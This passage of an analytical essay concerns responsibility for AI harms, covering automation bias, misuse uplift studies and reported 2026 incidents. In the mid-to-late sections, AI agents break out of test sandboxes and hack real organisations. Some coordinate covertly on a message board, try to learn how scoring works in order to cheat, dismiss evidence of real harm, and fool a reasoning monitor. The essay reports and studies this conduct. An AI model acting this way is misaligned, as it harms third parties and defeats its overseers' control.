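How common this is depends on the test. If the company should take on all of its AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee, 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI were wrong to move some of that fault to the victim or the user. If the three remaining parties should divide it in proportion to their existing shares, 27% moved too much to the victim or the user. In a real trial, the jurors who failed even this more lenient test would have cut the victim's compensation or increased what the user had to pay.

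Wasserziehr's worry that companies benefit when the public humanises AI has some support. In three studies, Joo (2024, *It's the AI's fault, not mine*) found that people who see a humanlike mind in an AI are more likely to blame it, and warned that it could become a scapegoat. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between the two, but they asked about the AI products jurors used every day, not the ones in the cases, so their result is only weak evidence against Joo's.

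The Argument's polling suggested that the public, when asked in general terms, wants companies to pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Such opinions may not predict a verdict, since a juror who wants strict standards for AI companies can still blame a particular user who looks careless.

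### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for blame that lands on the nearest person, even though that person had little control over the technology. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

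One of her cases is the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Video showed the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, looking down shortly before the crash. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also switched off the built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

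The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how rules can create such a zone. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, and within four and a half minutes the plane hit the water, killing all 228 people on board. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Elish points out that the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and that Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this model. She adds that American rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, which leaves only the pilot to blame if the handover then goes wrong.

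Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, and she does not think that operators are always blameless. She also describes a case from the 1980s in which a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses and its manufacturer was blamed, partly because months of investigation had already found the software error before the press reported it. We cannot tell from a few well-known accidents how often operators are blamed unfairly. But these accidents do illustrate a problem with blaming the nearest person, as the police chief did with Uber's safety driver, which is that everyone has an answer before anyone has looked for other causes.

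### Supervising an agent

Blaming the supervisor is less fair because supervision often fails. People tend to trust an automated system's output without checking it enough, which researchers call "automation bias". Elish cites decades of research showing that pilots' awareness generally declines as automation increases and that their skills fade without use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews similar findings for language models. People take fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced programmers assume that an agent will do what its plan describes.

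*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tracked the eye movements and results of 36 people as they completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent sometimes failed visibly and sometimes made errors that were easy to miss. Participants who missed these hidden errors were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the error but misread it.

People without technical backgrounds face the different problem of judging whether an agent is doing more than they asked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its tasks. Participants who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each and approved the overreaching ones 40% of the time. Some of these approvals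 may have been sensible. 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Letting it permanently delete an old work timesheet, as 35% did, is harder to defend.

Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked even less, because they mostly chose "ask me" and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, so this comparison is less reliable than the 40% figure. Participants in every group said they felt highly in control.

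In everyday use, people seem to approve nearly everything. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, which asks permission before it runs commands. Users approved 93% of requests. New users let the agent approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention, though a high approval rate may only mean that most requests are harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that fatigue also makes it risky to treat past approvals as a guide to what a user wants.

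Even an alert supervisor may lack the information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In most of these the user had approved everything in advance, but in 31 the request for approval did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a user who approves a setup script authorises whatever code it contains. Reports of failures cannot show how often a user's review prevented one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that a supervisor may need to know about more than the action itself to judge it. A request to rent a van looks innocent to someone who does not know about the package and the address in Krook's example.

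Supervision does help against some dangers. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent, on interfaces designed to manipulate users. Overseeing the agent helped them avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load.

Governments often require human supervision anyway. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default safeguard in new American policies on AI in government. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews such policies and objects that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which it concludes people mostly cannot do. It also concludes that the requirement creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability.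 When a law requires a supervisor who cannot supervise effectively, that person becomes what Elish calls a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

### Small stakes and rare disasters

An honest report of the ten die rolls earned 35 cents, so cheating could add at most 25, and nobody in Yan's experiment lost a real file. Most of the participants were recruited online and spent only minutes on their task. Such studies are good at showing what changes behaviour, because random assignment rules out most other explanations, but they are much worse at showing how often people would act similarly when lives depended on it. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but a supervisor who has approved a thousand harmless requests has little reason to expect the next one to matter.

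These experiments cannot measure very rare behaviour. If nobody in a study of *n* people does something terrible with an AI system, the researchers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For the 597 people in the first die-roll study, that limit would be about 1 in 200. To rule out a rate above one in a million, which is enough to make a yearly disaster likely among a million users, researchers would need about three million participants, and no ethics board would approve the study. The experiments therefore give evidence about how well ordinary users behave and supervise, but almost none about the few who might want to cause a catastrophe.

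### Whether accountability makes people careful

A good defense of the tool view against many of these results is that hardly anyone in the experiments had to answer for anything. An office worker whose agent deletes the company's files, by contrast, may lose her job. People who know they will have to answer for a machine's work may give it clearer instructions and check the results.

The die-roll study offers some support, since most people were honest when they had to write the rules themselves. But it tested how explicit the instructions were, and nobody in any group faced punishment. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) comes closer to testing accountability. Participants delegated 42% of their decisions to an AI when others could not see this, and 38% when others could. The difference is small, and it concerns whether people delegated, not how much care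 they took.

People who use agents regularly may also learn to supervise them differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. That is probably a better use of their attention than clicking "approve" hundreds of times. But it only works for problems they notice, and the programmers who missed hidden errors were often sure that everything was fine.

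Accountability also cannot give users skill or information they lack. The pilots of Flight 447 had a strong reason to take care, because their own lives depended on it, but they still did not understand what the plane was doing. The threat of blame should work better on users who are lazy or dishonest and know what they are asking for. Köbis and colleagues therefore recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim they did not know how a machine would interpret their instructions. The company that designs an agent usually decides whether it asks for explicit rules or offers a dial marked "profit", so even making users feel responsible is partly the developer's job.

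## Studies of how much harm one person can do with AI

Users' poor supervision of AI matters more when they can do more damage with it. The objection from the size of the harm starts from the claim that a more capable AI system lets a single user do more damage. If that is false, users are about as dangerous as they were before AI, and the threat of punishment should deter them about as well as it ever has. Researchers have tested the claim mostly in biology and computing.

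### The argument from catastrophic tools

AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* makes the most ambitious version of the claim, that AI endangers humanity's survival (an "x-risk") even if it only ever does what its users want. It argues that some technologies, such as engineered plagues, would threaten humanity if anyone developed them, and that AI will speed up their development and put them within reach of more people.

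One version of the argument is that AI could do most of the work in large projects, which have always needed many workers. That need has held back anyone who wanted to commit mass murder, because few people will help and others will try to stop it. The human helpers in the die-roll study provided a small version of this protection when they turned down most requests to cheat as much as possible. Another version is the "vulnerable world", in which a new technology gives small groups great destructive power without giving anyone else a way to defend themselves.

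AI Impacts lists objections that are mostly about how strong these effects are. Showing that AI raises a risk doesn't show by how much. AI should also speed up work on defences, and many other inventions have accelerated science in general. To settle the matter, someone has to measure how much AI adds to people's abilities.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous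 requests. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Both groups worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three of the tasks that made up the core of the work. The researchers found no significant difference on any single task either. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

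Some of the other results favour AI. On the task of keeping cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have cut people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

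The estimate is this vague because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The null result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

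Even a "modest uplift" from AI could matter when the harm is large enough. Suppose that, without AI, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone deliberately starts a pandemic costing $16 trillion. The expected loss is $16 billion a year, and it would rise by $6.4 billion if AI made the attack 1.4 times as likely. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and better results in a laboratory course need not raise the chance of an attack by the same factor.

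The trial also differs from a real attack, and the differences could make its results overstate or understate the risk. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, so a real attacker would have a harder job. But participants often could not tell when a model was wrong. A trained biologist who lacked only one skill might catch the errors and ask better questions, and so gain more from AI than a novice does. The models date from the summer of 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

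The developers' own assessments are more recent. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. Its September 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

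A company uses such a threshold to decide when to add safeguards. The threshold does not measure how many users would succeed at any task, and the company that sells the model also decides whether the model has crossed it. Still, a company that acts as if its model could help someone make a known weapon is not treating the 2025 trial as conclusive.

### The price of a new attack

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's researchers, working with the model Claude Mythos Preview, found a much faster attack on HAWK than experts had found in two years of review. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and in July 2026 it was a candidate for a US government standard. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and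 roughly $100,000 of computing. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave the model advice on managing the project.

Experts had thought that recovering a HAWK key of the smallest size would take about 2⁶⁴ steps. The new attack takes about 2³⁸, or about 67 million times fewer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it runs in under four hours on one large server. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, and nobody lost anything, because no product used the scheme. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls HAWK experimental. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June, before publishing it.

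Small criminal groups and quite a few individuals could raise $100,000, but that sum paid only for finding a weakness. A thief would also need a victim who relied on the broken scheme and a way to profit from breaking it. People also break such candidates without AI. An attack that ran in an hour on a laptop broke one of them, SIKE. In this case, AI added expertise that the researcher did not have, which is the kind of uplift the safety argument depends on.

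An attacker could also easily check whether an attack like this one worked by running it on a test key. Some of what these models produce is harder to check. Anthropic's second result concerned a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the model's method was correct.

### Twice as many flaws

So far the rise has mostly been in discoveries of software flaws, rather than in the successful attacks one might expect if AI gave every attacker this much help. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new flaws between January and mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck says that researchers found most of them with the help of AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that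 the share attackers have exploited has stayed at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws.

A constant share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws. Other counts show a smaller increase. Another VulnCheck analysis found that exploited flaws rose 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while recorded flaws rose 45% (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Cisco researchers found that newly published flaws were up 105% from a year earlier, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws were up 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, The Record).

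Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, deliberately does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of recorded flaws. More organisations can now register flaws, so part of the growth in recorded flaws has nothing to do with AI or danger. The 1.4% is therefore a poor measure of risk, and the number of exploited flaws is a better one.

Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. He thinks the warnings about AI go beyond the evidence, but adds that it is too early to be sure, because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public.

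Attackers seem to be getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. In one of Google's examples, an AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software by itself. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its announcement, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Google suspects that attackers use AI to study announcements and fixes for ways to break into systems that still lack the fix.

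AI helps defenders find flaws, but this is of little use to an organisation that takes longer to fix a flaw than attackers take to read about it. Repairs are also expensive. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos. They also see a run of outages in November, including at Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration, as a sign that rushed repairs are breaking systems.

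None of these counts settles how much harm one person can do, because they give the same weight to a flaw that exposes a hobbyist's blog as to one that could stop a national payment network. The safety argument is about the worst that a single user might do, and an average over 100,000 flaws is weak evidence of that.

### Losses compared with wealth

Earlier disasters give some idea of how much the harm could cost. Friedman's figures for Hurricane Katrina and the coronavirus pandemic appear above, in the discussion of companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. The usual example for cyberattacks is NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate. For comparison, the median American household had about $193,000 in wealth in the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances,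 and a share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

| Disaster | Estimated loss | Median households whose entire wealth would equal it | Compared with OpenAI's 2025 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya cyberattack | $10 billion | About 52,000 | 2% |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | About 650,000 | 25% |
| Coronavirus pandemic (United States only) | $16 trillion | About 83 million | 32 times as much |

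An ordinary user could not pay for the damage from any of these. A large AI company could probably pay for damage on the scale of the NotPetya cyberattack, though it has less cash available than its valuation. Making the developer liable instead of the user therefore helps a great deal with cyberattacks of the size seen so far, but very little with pandemics.

The table shows how large the losses could be, but not that one person with an AI model could cause them. Katrina was a hurricane, and the American and British governments blamed NotPetya on the Russian military. It is still unclear whether AI will let one person do what used to take a military unit, and the HAWK result is a small piece of evidence that it might.

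### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who want most defences downstream of the model, think society can manage these dangers much as it has managed earlier ones. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that organisations adopt AI slowly when the stakes are high, trusting a system with large tasks only after it has done well on small ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will switch it off long before putting it in charge of a factory.

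This seems right about hospitals and airlines, but less so about consumers. OpenAI opened its Dots agents to $20-a-month subscribers about two months after launching them. The argument also doesn't apply to attackers, who don't need a committee's approval to start using a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this limit in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

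Narayanan and Kapoor rely on better defences against attackers. People who protect a system can point AI at it first, and they know it better than any intruder. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with older automated programs that search software for flaws. These programs have outperformed humans for years and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders. In biology, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and society can intervene at each of these points, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The laboratory trial supports their argument about biology, since about 95% of the novices failed to finish the core tasks even with a laboratory and unfiltered models.

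They don't expect this to be painless. They recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and governments have been slow to pay for better defenses.

*AI is not normal technology* argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that a technology's effects can arrive gradually at first even if it does not resemble earlier technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, and their decision to give low priority to dangers they class as "speculative".

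But the most serious problem is harm that nobody can undo. Defenders of the internet learned from successful attacks. The shopping sites came back, engineers fixed the vulnerabilities, and the next attack was harder. People can learn this way only if they survive the early failures, and a new pathogen might kill millions before anyone had a vaccine. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge one version of this problem when they write that a careless company might be so large that it "might take down civilization with it" when it failed.

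They could reply that most of their proposals would be in place before an attack, which is true of screening DNA orders and strengthening hospital networks. But that makes the proposals prevention rules, or public spending with the same purpose. They disagree with many safety researchers about *where* to prevent harm, but neither side thinks punishing users afterwards is enough.

Their later essay shares one moral idea with the tool view. It objects to limits on what companies may release partly because these burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm. But compulsory DNA screening would also burden firms that are not directly responsible, so the objection is better read as a demand that such burdens be proportionate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that screening is proportionate and that requiring a licence for every powerful model would not be. Toner takes a similar view in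 *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, though she largely accepts that misuse could kill thousands or millions. She expects strict limits on access to be both ineffective and damaging to freedom.

### Open-weight models

The main reason to expect such limits to fail is that developers keep publishing models that anyone can download. A developer cannot close the account of someone who runs a copy at home, and that person can train the copy further until it stops refusing requests. Educated Guesswork describes safeguards on company-run models as modestly effective but notes that sophisticated users can turn to open models. The participants in the biology trial used models without filters, so they were in some ways more like these users than like ordinary customers.

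The claim that users are responsible fits open-weight models best, because once the files are public, the user decides what the model works on, which safeguards remain and when it stops. But holding users responsible is least adequate for these models, because the only person still in control could never pay for the damage from a large disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, a safeguard on a closed model mainly delays misuse by months. Anthropic used its lead to warn HAWK's designers before it published the attack. A software company can repair many flaws in half a year, but a government would find it harder to build up a programme of vaccines and DNA screening that quickly.

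A government could try to gain more time by restricting open-weight releases. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this would require licences and lasting state control over what researchers may publish, and that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still make the restrictions ineffective. Restrictions would also take useful tools away from defenders, including small organisations that cannot afford the leading companies' products. But a developer cannot take back a dangerous model it has published by mistake, so it has to test what strangers could do with the model before releasing it.

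## Incidents in which no person chose the harmful act

Before releasing a model, developers set it hacking exercises to find out what strangers could do with it. In several of these exercises in 2026, models broke into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. In Australia, a model broke into a government health service although its task was only to look up statistics.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

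In July, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym on its model GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never meant to release. Each agent had to break into software on a test machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, known as a flag. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the test in its own research environment, which should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from each other. It had left out the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

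OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. They began leaving each other messages on a shared service for installing software, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the unsolved 198. They then found a way through the service to the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

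OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. But they expected the scoring program to reject a flag obtained by cheating, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how a flag was obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

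Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its own data. OpenAI connected the break-in with its agents only on 20 July, after a security alert. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and taken passwords and a limited amount of other data.

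OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the incident "should never have occurred" and describes it as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". But people at OpenAI had several chances to prevent it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They fixed the weakness they knew about, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before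 the agents got into Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases found in that review, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. In each case, the task was to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The environments came from Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model could attack.

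| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
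| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic contacted the organisations affected by the first three incidents, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. The company wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which follows the engineering custom of reviewing failures without assigning blame. It accepted the duty to prevent a repeat without saying who was to blame.

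### Meta, Google and the British government's tests

Irregular was also involved when a Meta model broke into another company. According to CTV News, Meta said that an error by Irregular gave the model internet access during a security test, and that the model then exploited a weakness in an outside service. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites people familiar with the matter who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One of them said it had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta publicly attributed the error to Irregular, whereas Anthropic took on the fixes itself after a similar error in environments from Irregular.

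Google's case became public in September. The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies, and Google confirmed that its model had entered real companies' systems during tests.

In two other cases, outside organisations ran the tests. OpenAI (2026) describes a hacking exercise at Irregular in which one of its models attacked a real website that happened to share a name with the fictional target. In the second case, the British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which networks to attack and named some systems as off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. It later counted 19 events in which models exceeded the test's limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which opened accounts with outside services and used an access token that another developer's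 agent had left exposed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in the Institute's tests. The Institute noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour.

### The Australian government's websites

The Australian case began with a much more ordinary request. During training and evaluation in June, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model had difficulty getting the figures and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". The model got into a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, where it ran commands and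 retrieved internal files. OpenAI was running the model on the live internet without the full safeguards of its public products.

OpenAI's agents also reached systems at three other public bodies, though in some cases the material may have been publicly available. The company found no sign that the agents had seen individual medical records. *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the Medicare case as arguably the first breach of a government network by an AI system.

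Services Australia learned about the break-in from OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay in notifying the agency from documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed an agency inbox meant for tips from the public, and staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

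Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company "should have handled our responsibilities better" and called the breaches accidental (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Nobody at OpenAI blamed whoever wrote the question about skin medicines.

### When the developer is also the user

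If a person had chosen the harmful act, it would have made little difference to who was responsible, because that person was working on OpenAI's behalf. In most of these incidents the developer was also the user, because it trained the model, gave it the task and decided to run it. The same company would therefore be responsible whether responsibility lay with users or developers. Quiggin's rule of joint liability would change nothing in the Medicare case, because OpenAI both wrote the prompt and made the software.

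The incidents are therefore weak evidence about who should be responsible when the user is an ordinary customer. If a pharmacist had asked a commercial agent the same question about skin medicines, she would not have known about the earlier warnings and could not have changed how the agent was trained. She would probably have used a product with more safeguards than the experimental model, but the developer provides those too.

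The British tests come closer to separating the two roles. The Institute wrote the instructions and opened the internet connection, while the developers had trained the models. The Institute's staff test AI models for a living and still did not anticipate what the agents would do with the connection, so it is hard to expect more foresight from the pharmacist. *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February 2026, describes the same problem and finds no clear way to assign responsibility among an agent's owner, its user and whoever deployed it.

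### Bad set-ups or bad conduct

People who see AI as a tool tend to blame these incidents on human mistakes. Quiggin and Hulio would point to the open connections, the ignored alarms and the decision to run powerful models without safeguards. The National (2026) quotes a critic who had expected somebody to go to prison over the Hugging Face incident and complained that the press was discussing "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* quotes a commentator saying of the model, "It was told to do it, and it did it."

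This is only partly right, because OpenAI told its agents to hack the test software but didn't tell them to hack Hugging Face. Still, a lot of evidence supports the general point. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations by testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". Anthropic thinks its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In July it described the first three as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It had told the models that everything around them was simulated, and they had apparently treated this as true.

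By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers reran parts of the incidents after editing the evidence the model saw. When they gave Claude Mythos 5 stronger hints that it was on the real internet, it was more likely to mention that it might cause real harm, but it mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system.

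Anthropic concluded that the model had tended to discount or misread evidence that its surroundings were real, in ways that justified continuing. It also found the model reckless, meaning willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. For instance, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the malicious package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign that its surroundings were not real.

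When Anthropic tested new monitoring software on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor also concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and it raised no alarm. This is a problem for anyone supervising an agent by reading its reasoning.

The Claude Opus 4.7 incident better supports the other reading, which blames the set-up. The model identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted, and it became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that it did not have permission. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented the incident.

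Ignorance does not excuse the OpenAI agents in the same way. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined the attack despite recognising that it went beyond their task. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Other agents read the same board, called the attack unethical and refused to take part. They were all in the same environment, so it cannot fully explain why only some attacked.

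OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high score, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one training run. Nobody had decided to teach the model to break into things, so this is a real case of the gap between score and intention described earlier.

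The two readings are compatible, because a bad set-up explains how the models could reach outside systems and their conduct explains why they broke in. Neither excuses the companies. Köhler's test is whether people took due care given what they knew. OpenAI had seen its agents reach the internet weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, so that case is a poor example of a responsibility gap, even though nobody chose the attack. Anthropic's position is less clear, because it had reported milder versions of this behaviour in earlier models, but its tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 would go this far.

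The difference matters more for preventing the next incident. If the set-up is the whole problem, a developer can solve it by sealing off its tests. But customers cannot seal off an agent such as Muse or Dots, which needs the internet to shop or send email. They depend on the model behaving well and on the safeguards around it, which do seem to help. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure in the ExploitGym test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Its newer models committed a severely harmful act in about 30% of simulated repeats of the Mythos 5 case, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5 itself. That rate is still high, though the researchers built the exercise to provoke such behaviour.

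### What these reports leave out

Most of what anyone knows about these incidents comes from the companies responsible for them, which have reasons to describe them favourably. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about another incident, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI's early accounts can also be incomplete. The September email to Services Australia said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords, but OpenAI's published statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

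Outside investigators help, but they depend on the company's cooperation. OpenAI set the scope of the study by Wijk and colleagues and could redact anything not already public. The researchers say they noted every omission important to their conclusions. They also admit that they weighed the risk that a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting investigators in.

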